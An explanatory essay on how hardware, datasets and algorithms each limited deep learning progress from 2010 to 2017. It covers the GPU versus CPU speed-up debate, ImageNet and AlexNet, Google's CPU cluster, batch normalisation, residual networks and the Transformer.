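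*Distributed Deep Learning Using Synchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2016) reports that a network published by Frank Seide and colleagues in 2011 made 33% fewer word errors than a well-trained Gaussian mixture system on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each, with about 25 million parameters between the hidden layers alone, twice as many as in the largest digit network of 2010. The 33% reduction came from a change of method as well as more compute, so it does not measure what faster processors contributed.

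### Intel's comparison

In June 2010, researchers at Intel disputed the large speed-ups that GPU programmers were reporting in many fields. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) compared a GTX 280 GPU with a four-core Core i7-960 CPU. The researchers ran 14 small programs on both, including sorting, option pricing and fluid simulation, and tuned the code for each chip or used the best version they could find. On average, the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast.

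The individual results ranged from half to 15 times the CPU's speed. The 2.5 matches the geometric mean of the 14 published ratios, which gives less weight to extreme values. Their ordinary mean is 3.6.

Three of the programs resemble operations in neural network training:

| Program | Core i7-960 | GTX 280 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 94 billion FLOP/s | 364 billion FLOP/s | 3.9 |
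| Convolution | 1,250 million pixels/s | 3,500 million pixels/s | 2.8 |
| Adding a multiple of one list of numbers to another | 16.8 GB/s | 88.8 GB/s | 5.3 |

The convolution program applied a filter, such as a blur, to a picture, so it is only a rough guide to a network layer that applies hundreds of filters at once. The third program has the same form as a parameter update, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the parameters.

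Lee and colleagues argued that many of the large speed-ups came from comparing carefully tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code. Another group had reported that a fluid simulation ran 114 times faster on a GPU. The ratio fell to 5 once the CPU program used all the processor's cores, processed several numbers per instruction and accessed memory in a better order.

Their figures leave out the time for moving data between the computer's main memory and the card. Omitting this time favours the GPU, but it matters little for neural networks as long as the parameters stay on the card throughout training.

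### The replies

Several critics pointed out that the GPU was old. Anderson, Catanzaro and colleagues noted in *Considerations When Evaluating Microprocessor Platforms* that Nvidia had released the GTX 280 in June 2008, while the CPU had come out in October 2009. Cireşan and colleagues found that their convolutional program ran two to three times faster when they replaced a GTX 285, from the same generation as the GTX 280, with a newer GTX 480. But they had written the program to rely on the newer card's cache, so the figure may overstate the improvement for code tuned to the older card.

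The blogger mrb also objected on price. *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* pointed out that AMD's HD 5870 card cost about $390 and the Intel CPU about $570. He calculated that the card offered 16 times as much performance per dollar, scaling Intel's 2.5-fold speed-up for the GTX 280 by the ratio of the two cards' peak arithmetic speeds. This overstates the HD 5870's advantage, because several of the 14 programs were limited by memory speed and would not have sped up in proportion. He was right about the price, and also that one of Intel's peak figures for the GTX 280 was too low, because it counted either a multiplication or an addition per step for the GPU but both for the CPU.

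Nvidia doubted that Intel had tuned the GPU programs properly. Feldman (2010) reported in *GPU Computing II* that Nvidia's Andy Keane also listed ten applications whose users had measured speed-ups of 100 times or more. The objection about tuning is weak for matrix multiplication, because Lee and colleagues used Nvidia's own library on the GPU and Intel's on the CPU. Keane made a better argument when he questioned whether Intel's CPU optimisations reflected actual practice, as HotHardware reported in *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*.

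Anderson and colleagues at Berkeley developed this point. Someone who writes an application usually starts with an old single-core program, redesigns it for a GPU and reports the total gain. That gain is real for everyone who used the old program, but it reflects the redesign as well as the new chip and should not be presented as a comparison of chips. In one of their examples, a group had rewritten a speech recogniser for both CPUs and GPUs. Compared with a program on one CPU core, the new version was 3.4 times as fast on a quad-core Core i7 and 10.5 times as fast on a GTX 280. The GPU was therefore about 3 times as fast as the whole CPU, close to Intel's average.

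Both companies had an interest in the outcome. Intel sold CPUs, and its own graphics processor, Larrabee, had been repeatedly delayed. Feldman also described a Georgia Tech study, partly funded by Intel, which found that a GPU was equivalent to only one or two quad-core CPUs on irregular scientific calculations. The speech recogniser is useful evidence because it supports a modest ratio and comes from a paper that criticised Intel's methods.

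Later work on neural networks also supports Intel's complaint about untuned CPU programs. For the speech network with seven hidden layers, *Distributed Deep Learning Using Synchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent* reports that a tuned program on two CPU machines beat the published result for a cluster of 80. The two machines belonged to an Intel cluster and had newer chips, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

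### Why the speed-ups ranged from 2.5 to 73

The reported ratios can be checked against the machines' peak speeds. Each core of these CPUs could do at most eight FLOP per clock cycle, four multiplications and four additions. Multiplying this by the number of cores and the clock speed gives the peaks below. The GTX 280's peak was 622 billion FLOP/s, or 933 billion counting an extra multiplication that programs could not always use.

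| Comparison | CPU peak, billion FLOP/s | GPU peak ÷ CPU peak | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, four cores at 3.2 GHz | 102 | 6–9 | 3.9 (matrix multiplication) |
| Cireşan and colleagues (2010), four cores at 2.66 GHz | 85 | 7–11 | 40 |
| Raina and colleagues, two cores at 3.16 GHz | 51 | 12–18 | 13–73 |

In Intel's test, matrix multiplication reached 92% of the CPU's peak speed but only 59% of the lower peak figure given for the GPU, so the GPU's measured speed-up over the CPU was smaller than the ratio of their peaks.

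Raina and colleagues also did mostly matrix multiplication, but their CPU had half the peak arithmetic speed of Intel's. On their two smaller models, the GPU was 13 and 16 times as fast as the CPU, which the difference in hardware could explain even if the CPU program had no faults. On larger models, where the CPU had slowed down, the GPU was 68 and 73 times as fast, far more than the ratio of their peak speeds.

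The 40-fold speed-up needs a different explanation, because Cireşan and colleagues processed one image at a time. For each image, the GPU had to read every parameter in the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, then write the new value. At 4 bytes per number, this meant 16 bytes of memory traffic per parameter for only 6 FLOP. The group reported up to 5 billion parameter updates per second, which corresponds to 30 billion FLOP/s and 80 GB per second. The GPU used about 5% of its peak arithmetic speed but more than half of its peak memory speed of 141 GB per second. Memory limited the training, so the third program in Intel's test, with its ratio of 5.3, is the best guide to the hardware's advantage.

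A CPU 40 times slower would have moved about 2 GB per second and used less than 1% of its peak arithmetic. Intel's CPU moved 16.8 GB per second in a similar task. The Core 2 Quad in the 2010 experiment was an older chip with slower memory, but that probably explains only part of the gap. The rest would come from the CPU program. In 2012, Cireşan and colleagues described the baseline for their GPU speed-ups as serial code, which runs on a single core.

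If the GPU was 5.3 times as fast as a well-written program on the Core i7-960, that program would have trained the largest digit network in about three and a half weeks rather than six months. A patient group could have done that once. But training all five networks, which took the GPU 15 days, would have taken the CPU eleven weeks, not counting the trial runs needed to choose their sizes and settings.

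## 2012–2013: AlexNet, ImageNet and the alternative of CPU clusters

### How ImageNet was built

Fei-Fei Li became a computer science professor at Princeton in January 2007. As a doctoral student she had assembled Caltech 101, a set of about 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had learned that algorithms tended to do better with larger and more varied training sets. She now wanted photographs of nearly every kind of object people can name. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* traces this ambition to an estimate that the average person recognises roughly 30,000 kinds of object.

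Li and her student Jia Deng called the new collection ImageNet. They took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) report in *ImageNet* that only about 10% of image search results showed the right object, so they gathered more than 10,000 candidate images per category. To get that many, they also searched for longer phrases, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

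Someone then had to look at the candidates. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, estimated the work for 40,000 categories, with three people checking each image at a rate of two images a second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 19 years.

The labelling would have taken 19 years without a break, and Li had planned to hire undergraduates to do it. The group considered letting an algorithm do part of the sorting, but then the dataset could be no more accurate than the best algorithms of the time. They found enough workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part.

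Each worker saw a set of candidate images with a definition of the category and marked the ones that matched. Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so several people judged each image, with the number depending on the category. Deng and colleagues first had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category to estimate how reliable the votes were. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so the program collected more votes for Burmese cats. An independent check of 80 categories found that 99.7% of the images were correctly labelled.

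By 2009 ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. The ImageNet team aimed for 50 million images within two years but ended up with about 15 million in 22,000 categories, still more than 1,600 times as many images as Caltech 101.

### Why colleagues doubted it

The main doubt was whether algorithms could make use of so many images. "I think you've taken this idea way too far," a mentor told Li in 2007. Most researchers worked on better models and tested them on small datasets. The conference that accepted the ImageNet paper in 2009 gave it a poster rather than a talk.

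To attract interest, Li turned part of the collection into an annual contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it had drawn more than fifty institutions. Contestants received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and had to classify 150,000 others. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.

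The first two contests seemed to confirm the doubts. Entries based on support vector machines won both, with a top-5 error of 28.2% in 2010 and barely less in 2011. Li later wrote that she had begun to wonder whether the bet on ImageNet was lost. The labelled images were available to everyone in those two years, but the methods in use gained little from them.

### AlexNet: compute

A convolutional network from the University of Toronto won the 2012 contest. It became known as AlexNet, after its main programmer, Alex Krizhevsky. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and 60 million parameters, compared with about 60,000 in LeNet-5, a 1998 network of similar design. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, as they describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The cards had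 cost about $500 each when they came out.

AlexNet needed two GTX 580 cards because training it took more memory than one card had. Each card had 3 GB, and training used about 2 GB on each, according to the slides that Krizhevsky and colleagues presented at the contest workshop. The parameters take up only 240 MB at 4 bytes each, but training also has to store gradients and the intermediate values for every image in a batch of 128.

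Each card therefore held half of the filters (the sliding grids of parameters). To limit traffic, the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. The third convolutional layer used the outputs of both cards, while the fourth and fifth used only those on their own card. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a one-card network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. The two-card network had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower and took slightly less time to train.

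The total training compute follows from the arithmetic for one image. A forward pass takes about 1.43 billion FLOP, and a full training step takes three times as much:

1.2 × 10⁶ images × 90 passes × 3 × 1.43 × 10⁹ FLOP ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The workshop slides list 630 million connections, which implies 1.26 billion FLOP for a forward pass and a total about 12% lower. By either estimate, the training run took several million times as much arithmetic as the 1989 digit reader.

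The rule of six operations per parameter per token would underestimate the total number of training operations by a factor of about 12 if each image counted as one token. Based on the filter sizes in the paper, the convolutional layers hold only about 4% of the parameters but perform about 90% of the multiplications.

A GTX 580 has a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so two of them could have performed between 1.4 and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in the five to six days of training. The training program used roughly 30% of that capacity. Loading the images did not slow the cards much, because while they trained on one batch, the computer copied the next one to the cards, altered the images for the one after that, and read a fourth from disk.

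### AlexNet: data

Even with 1.2 million labelled images, the network overfitted badly unless the group took steps to prevent it. Choosing one of 1,000 categories conveys about 10 bits of information, so the labels contained about 12 million bits for setting 60 million parameters.

One step was data augmentation. The group shrank every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random patches of 224 by 224 pixels, half of them mirrored. With 32 possible shifts in each direction and two orientations, this makes

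32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048

versions of each image. The versions are very similar, so they are worth far less than 2,048 new photographs, and in 90 passes the network could see at most 90 of them. But Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that without the patches they would have had to use a much smaller network. The CPU cut out the patches while the cards were busy with the previous batch, so the augmentation cost no training time. The group also varied the colours to imitate changes in lighting, which lowered the top-1 error (the share of images for which the best guess is wrong) by more than one point.

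### AlexNet: algorithms

Earlier networks mostly used non-linear functions that level off for large inputs, which made the vanishing gradient worse. The slope of one such function, the sigmoid, never exceeds one quarter, so seven layers can shrink the error signal by a factor of 4⁷, or about 16,000, unless large parameters make up for it (Dive into Deep Learning, *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*). AlexNet used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope is 1 for every active unit.

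Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the benefit of ReLU on a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs. The network reached a training error of 25% six times faster with ReLU than with tanh, an older function that levels off. For that network, switching to ReLU saved as much time as hardware six times faster would have. The speedup varies with the network's design, but if it had been the same for AlexNet, training with tanh would have taken about a month instead of under a week.

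Dropout used extra computation to make up for a shortage of data. At each training step, AlexNet set a random half of the outputs to zero in two of its fully connected layers. This roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

The paper gives separate figures for several other choices:

| Choice | Reduction in top-1 error, points | Reduction in top-5 error, points |
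|---|---|---|
| Keeping any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not given |
| Twice as many filters, on two cards | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging the guesses for ten patches of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Response normalisation scales down an output when neighbouring filters respond strongly at the same position. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and in AlexNet the neighbourhoods overlapped.

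The table does not fully explain AlexNet's lead, because the effects may depend on one another. On the 2010 test images, AlexNet's top-5 error was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier method. The four reductions in top-5 error add up to 4.0 points, less than half of that gap. Dropout and the random patches may have mattered more, but the paper gives no error rate without them. Later networks replaced response normalisation with a different method, and Dive into Deep Learning omits it from its version of AlexNet.

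### Seven networks and extra photographs

The contest result usually quoted for AlexNet, a top-5 error of 15.3% against 26.2% for the runner-up, belongs to seven networks rather than one.

| Entry | Top-5 error, 2012 contest |
|---|---|
| Runner-up | 26.2% |
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| One larger network, pre-trained on 15 million images | 16.6% |
| Average of the five and two pre-trained networks | 15.3% |

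A single network accounted for 8.0 of the 10.9 points between first and second place. Averaging five networks added 1.8 points but took five times the training compute. Including two more networks, pretrained on all of ImageNet, added the last 1.1. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, which used hand-designed descriptions of the image, so averaging does not explain the single network's lead.

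By a rough version of the doubling test, enlarging the network helped more than adding photographs. Doubling the number of filters lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points. Pre-training on about 12 times as many images, which is more than three doublings, lowered it by 1.6 points, and part of that may have come from the extra convolutional layer in the pre-trained networks. But most of the extra photographs showed objects outside the contest's 1,000 categories, and more pictures of objects in those categories might have helped more. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected both faster GPUs and bigger datasets to improve their results.

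### A thousand machines without graphics cards

A few months before the contest, Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford published a much larger experiment in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012). They trained an autoencoder with a billion parameters for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. The training data were unlabeled single frames from 10 million YouTube videos.

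Le and colleagues spread each copy of the network over 169 machines, which each held some of the parameters, and trained five copies at once on different portions of the data. Each copy fetched the current parameters from a central store, calculated a gradient from 100 images and sent it back without waiting for the other copies. A broken machine therefore delayed only one copy, but a copy could be working with parameters that the others had already changed.

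The cluster influenced the design of the network. Each unit received input from only a small patch of the image, which reduced the traffic between machines. Unlike in a convolutional network, units at different positions did not share parameters, which is why the network had a billion parameters.

One unit in the network learned to respond to faces without labels showing which training frames contained them. It distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face" and 74% for the best of 100,000 simple filters.

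The group then trained the network further to recognize objects, using ImageNet labels and 2,000 machines for a week. The network classified 19.2% of the images correctly on the 2009 version of ImageNet, which has about 10,000 categories. AlexNet with one extra layer reached 32.6% on the same version. The two groups split the images into training and test sets differently, but this hardly affects the results.

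The cluster did worse than AlexNet despite having ample computing power. If each core could do 20 billion FLOP/s, a little less than a core of the Intel chip in the 2010 comparison, the 16,000 cores had a peak of 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 100 times that of Krizhevsky's two cards. The difference was in the methods. AlexNet shared parameters across positions and used dropout and random patches to limit overfitting, while Le and colleagues used no such measures in the classifiers they added for ImageNet.

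### The same scale on three machines

The following year, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated the YouTube experiment with GPUs in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*. Their servers held four Nvidia GTX 680 cards each. Andrew Ng, who had worked on the 2009 GPU study and on Google's cluster, was also in the group.

Connecting the servers was harder than programming the cards. A network that fits on one card might have 250 million parameters, which take up 1 GB. Copying them over ordinary Ethernet takes at least 8 seconds, while a card can calculate the gradient for an image in milliseconds, so the cards would have been idle nearly all the time. Coates and colleagues therefore used InfiniBand, a connection built for supercomputers that carries up to 56 gigabits per second, and gave each card one region of the image to process.

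They also had to change the network to suit the cards. When every unit takes input from its own patch, the table of parameters is mostly zeros, and fast matrix multiplication routines do not apply. Their first program reached 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the units into blocks, with all the units in a block taking input from the same patch. This turned the calculation into many ordinary matrix multiplications and raised the speed to between 700 and 885 billion FLOP/s.

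| System | Hardware | Training time | Machine-days | Parameters | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cluster, 2012 | 1,000 machines, 16,000 CPU cores | 3 days | 3,000 | 1 billion | 81.7% |
| GPU servers, 2013 | 3 machines, 12 GPUs | about 2 days | about 6 | 1.8 billion | 88.2% |
| GPU servers, 2013 | 16 machines, 64 GPUs | about 3 days | about 48 | 11.2 billion | 86.5% |

Neither group published a price, so machine-days are the best guide to cost, and by that measure the GPU version was about 500 times cheaper. This overstates the advantage somewhat, since a server with four graphics cards costs more than one without. The ratio also reflects more than the difference between the chips. The Google cluster's estimated peak was about 27 times what the 12 cards could do with well-optimised code, so the cluster either used its processors much less fully or made many more passes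 through the data. Some of its cores did no training arithmetic because Le and colleagues had assigned them to read data or send it to other machines.

The largest network in the table had six times as many parameters as the one with 1.8 billion, but it did worse on faces, cats and human bodies. Compute was therefore no longer the bottleneck for this training method on unlabelled video frames. Coates and colleagues suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

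### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, proposed a general explanation for successes like AlexNet's. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Their main methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but researchers could not show what large networks could do until chips made for video games turned out to suit them.

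The history up to 2013 supports part of this. Support vector machines, which had won the first two ImageNet contests, were poorly suited to graphics cards, as Steinkraus and colleagues had noted in 2005. Coates and colleagues replaced a network in which every unit had its own patch of the input with one that the cards could process quickly. Nobody had shown that the new arrangement recognised objects better.

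Researchers chose among the methods that suited GPUs by their accuracy on labelled data. The restricted Boltzmann machines of 2009 and the 11-billion-parameter autoencoder ran well on graphics cards, as AlexNet did, but AlexNet was much more accurate on ImageNet than the unsupervised approach.

Convolutional networks had also done well without GPUs, for example on handwritten digits in 2003, although poor hardware had kept them small.

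The word "lottery" also understates researchers' influence on the outcome. They wrote the software that made graphics cards usable for neural networks, at first by expressing a network's computations as graphics operations. Hooker could reply that this effort went to ideas that already nearly suited the chips. The disagreement is hard to settle with evidence, because an idea that nobody had the resources to test leaves no results to compare.

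### Would CPUs have been enough?

Understanding AI claims that the two cards trained AlexNet hundreds of times faster than a CPU could have. The hardware does not support such a large figure. Their combined peak was about 31 times that of the quad-core Core i7-960 from Intel's 2010 comparison, and the speed they sustained was about 10 times what that CPU reached in matrix multiplication. If convolutions had run as fast as matrix multiplication, the CPU would have trained one AlexNet in

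4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP ÷ 9.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s ≈ 4.9 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about eight weeks. That is slow but not impossible. The trouble is that one successful run was only a small part of the work. The five networks in the contest average would have kept the CPU busy for more than nine months, and the group also had to train networks to find out which layers, functions and settings to use.

The simplest way to divide training among several computers is to give each one part of every batch and combine the gradients. For AlexNet, one set of gradients is 240 MB, which takes about 2 seconds to send over gigabit Ethernet. Training consisted of roughly 840,000 updates, so sending one set per update would have taken 19 days, however many machines shared the arithmetic. Larger batches, a faster network or the asynchronous method that Le and colleagues used would have reduced this time.

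Google had enough processors to overcome these problems. Its cluster would have needed to use only about 0.3% of its estimated peak to match the two cards, so Google could probably have trained AlexNet on CPUs in 2012 if anyone there had chosen that design. The researchers using the cluster were instead trying to get networks to learn from unlabelled images, which looked promising because labels were expensive. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were graduate students, and $1,000 worth of graphics cards let them test a different idea without a data centre.

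Groups without a cluster would have waited longer. If CPU speed had doubled every two years, closing a tenfold gap would have taken six to seven years. Better algorithms could have shortened the wait, since later methods reached AlexNet's accuracy with much less compute, but researchers would have found those methods more slowly if each experiment had taken two months.

ImageNet would have existed without GPUs. Li's group was hardly thinking about neural networks when it built the collection, and it did not need GPUs for the labelling. The 1.2 million photographs would still have been available from 2010, but a university group could not yet have afforded the processors to train a network on them.

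## 2013–2017: data and algorithms as the visible limits

After AlexNet, a university group could afford the processors needed to train a leading image network, and researchers turned to data and methods. If GPUs ever moved the bottleneck away from processors, the evidence should be clearest in these years. The argument for putting data first is older and came from work on language.

### The older case for data

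A grammar checker has to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Nobody has to label training examples for this task by hand, because any well-edited text already contains the correct word. A program hides the word and trains a learner to predict it. For *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) collected a billion words of English, a thousand times as many as earlier work on the problem had used. They trained four simple learning methods on increasingly large portions of the text.

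Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text, and it was still rising at a billion words. A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reported that the worst of five methods did better with about 20 million words than the best did with one million. A method that only counted which word had appeared between the same neighbours was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion.

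Banko and Brill concluded that researchers should put more effort into collecting labelled text and less into comparing methods on small collections. They also found that more text could not fix every error. They examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the helpful clue had never appeared in the training text, so more text might have fixed the problem. In another 42%, the method's inputs did not contain enough information to choose the right word, however much text it had seen.

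The free labels also mattered. In another experiment, only the first million words had correct labels, and a committee of ten classifiers labelled more text. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. With a billion correctly labelled words, it was 98.8%. For most language tasks, people would have had to label the text. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of a billion words by hand would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million.

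Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), all at Google, suggested a way around this cost in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They recommended tasks for which people already produce large amounts of data in daily life, even if the data are noisy and unlabelled, and argued that memorising examples is a good policy when there are enough of them. They also thought that a trillion words of unfiltered web text could be the basis of a complete model for certain tasks, but researchers lacked an algorithm to extract that model.

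### GPU training without CUDA

Krizhevsky had written AlexNet's GPU code himself, but by 2014 researchers could use frameworks, which are software libraries of ready-made layers. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) developed one of them, Caffe, at Berkeley. Users listed a network's layers in a plain text file, and Caffe supplied the forward and backward calculations for each one. It ran CUDA code underneath but had interfaces for Python and MATLAB, which many scientists already knew.

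Each framework still had its own CUDA routines, and its programmers had to retune them for every new generation of GPUs. Nvidia took over this work with cuDNN, a library of routines for convolution and other common operations. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) explains how the library turns a convolution into a multiplication by a matrix of image patches. Storing the whole matrix would fill the card's memory with copied pixels, so the GPU builds small pieces of it in fast on-chip memory as it carries out the multiplication.

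cuDNN made Caffe 36% faster on a standard network. Depending on the batch size, it ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of Krizhevsky's newer code. More importantly, researchers could now train a standard convolutional network without writing any parallel code, and their programs would also run well on the next card. With no changes by the user, the same routines reached 23% to 35% of peak speed on an Nvidia K40 and 30% to 51% on the newer GTX 980. Most entries in the 2014 ImageNet contest had already used GPUs, and cuDNN made their use more widespread.

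### Batch normalisation

An obvious use for the extra computing power was to add layers, but deep networks were difficult to train. Every update changes the outputs of the early layers and therefore the inputs of all the later ones, so researchers had to choose the starting parameters carefully and keep the updates small.

In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) proposed rescaling the inputs to each non-linear function. For each unit, the program subtracts the mean of the values across the current batch and divides by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The program then multiplies the results by one learned parameter and adds another, so that training can undo the rescaling where it does harm.

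They tested the method on Inception, a Google image network, using the ImageNet contest data:

| Version | Updates needed for 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| The same, retuned, with updates 5 times larger | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, retuned, with updates 30 times larger | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

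Batch normalisation alone cut the number of updates needed by a factor of about 2.3. Ignoring the time that the normalisation itself takes, this shortened training as much as a GPU 2.3 times faster would have. With retuning, the number of updates fell by a factor of almost 15. The retuning included other changes, such as removing dropout, but it depended on batch normalisation, because making the original network's updates five times larger caused its parameters to overflow.

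### Deeper networks that did worse

Batch normalisation allowed networks with dozens of layers to begin learning. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), by He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, then described a different problem. Adding layers to an already deep network raised its error on the training images as well as on new ones, so overfitting could not be the cause.

The result was surprising because a deeper network can copy a shallower one. If the extra layers pass their input on unchanged, both networks have the same outputs and training error. Parameters that would let the deeper network match the shallower one therefore existed, but training did not find them.

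Kaiming He and colleagues trained the 34-layer network for three times as many updates, and the problem remained. They suspected that very deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly. If so, enough compute would eventually have solved the problem, but the amount needed would have been impractical. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) attributes the problem to vanishing or exploding gradients, a common explanation. But He and colleagues had evidence against vanishing gradients, because their networks used batch normalisation and they had checked that the gradients kept a healthy size.

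Their solution was to add the input of each small group of layers to its output:

output = F(x) + x,

where x is the input and F is the calculation that the layers perform. A plain group of layers can pass its input on unchanged only if training finds parameters that reproduce it. With the addition, called a residual connection, the layers only have to bring F close to zero. The connection adds no parameters and almost no arithmetic, so He and colleagues could compare plain and residual networks of the same size and cost.

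| Layers | FLOP per image, forward pass | Top-1 error, plain | Top-1 error, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3.6 billion | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 7.2 billion | 28.54% | 25.03% |
| 50 | 7.6 billion | not given | 22.85% |
| 101 | 15.2 billion | not given | 21.75% |
| 152 | 22.6 billion | not given | 21.43% |

Doubling the arithmetic by going from 18 to 34 layers slightly raised the plain network's error but lowered the residual network's by almost three percentage points. The algorithm was therefore the bottleneck for plain networks of this depth. After He and colleagues changed it, more compute lowered the error again, although the last 51 layers reduced it by only 0.3 points. An average of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%, compared with 15.3% for the AlexNet entry three years earlier.

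*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports a similar pattern in simplified networks. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.5 in plain networks but by only 1.5 in residual ones. The comparison slightly favours the residual networks because the 44-layer plain network could only train with updates a tenth as large, so it may have made less progress in the same number of passes through the data.

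On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, data became the next limit. Residual networks' error on new images fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110. A network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty and got fewer than 0.1% of the training images wrong, but its error on new images was 7.93%. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images.

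### The Transformer

The recurrent networks usually used for language processing could not make full use of a GPU. A recurrent network reads a sentence one token at a time and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state. It needs the hidden state for the fourth token before it can compute the one for the fifth, so a layer takes 50 successive steps to read a 50-token sentence. More arithmetic units can't speed this up, because each step has too little work to divide among them. Processing many sentences together helps, but the card's memory limits how many fit.

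Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. Their network, the Transformer, relates tokens to one another through attention:

1. Each token's list of numbers is multiplied by three tables of parameters to give a query, a key and a value.
2. The network multiplies every query by every key, which gives a score for each pair of tokens.
3. For each token, it converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
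4. The token's output is the average of all the values, using those weights.

If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key, the whole calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V,

where softmax is the function that produces the weights. Both products are ordinary matrix multiplications that cover all the tokens at once. Vaswani and colleagues chose this way of scoring pairs over an alternative of similar theoretical cost because fast matrix multiplication code already existed for it.

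Attention itself ignores word order, so the network adds numbers that encode each token's position. During training, it also hides later tokens when predicting the next one. Because the correct translation is already known during training, the network can predict every position in parallel. When it translates a new sentence, it still has to produce tokens one at a time.

In this design, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. For single sentences, the benefits outweighed this drawback. The table compares systems for translating English into German. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher is better.

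| System | Main component | BLEU | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | recurrence | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S | convolution | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, base | attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big Transformer scored 3.8 points higher than Google's recurrent system GNMT with about the same compute. Parallel processing cannot be the whole reason, because ConvS2S also processed all positions at once, yet the base Transformer beat it with a third of the compute. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that attention also connects any two words in one step, while convolution needs several layers to connect distant ones.

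The big Transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight Nvidia P100 cards. It used seven times as much compute as the base version and scored 1.1 points higher, so the new algorithm also gave researchers a reason to want more processors.

### Three hundred million photographs

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out that image networks and GPUs had both grown since 2012, but the largest training set in common use had not. Even a residual network with 101 layers was still trained on ImageNet's contest set of about a million images. The researchers tested the effect of a much larger set, JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories.

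An algorithm labelled these images using web pages, the links between them and users' behaviour, much as Halevy and colleagues had recommended. About 20% of the labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues first trained a 101-layer residual network on the whole collection, or on random subsets of 10, 30 or 100 million images, then trained it further on smaller, carefully labelled sets for tasks such as finding objects in photographs.

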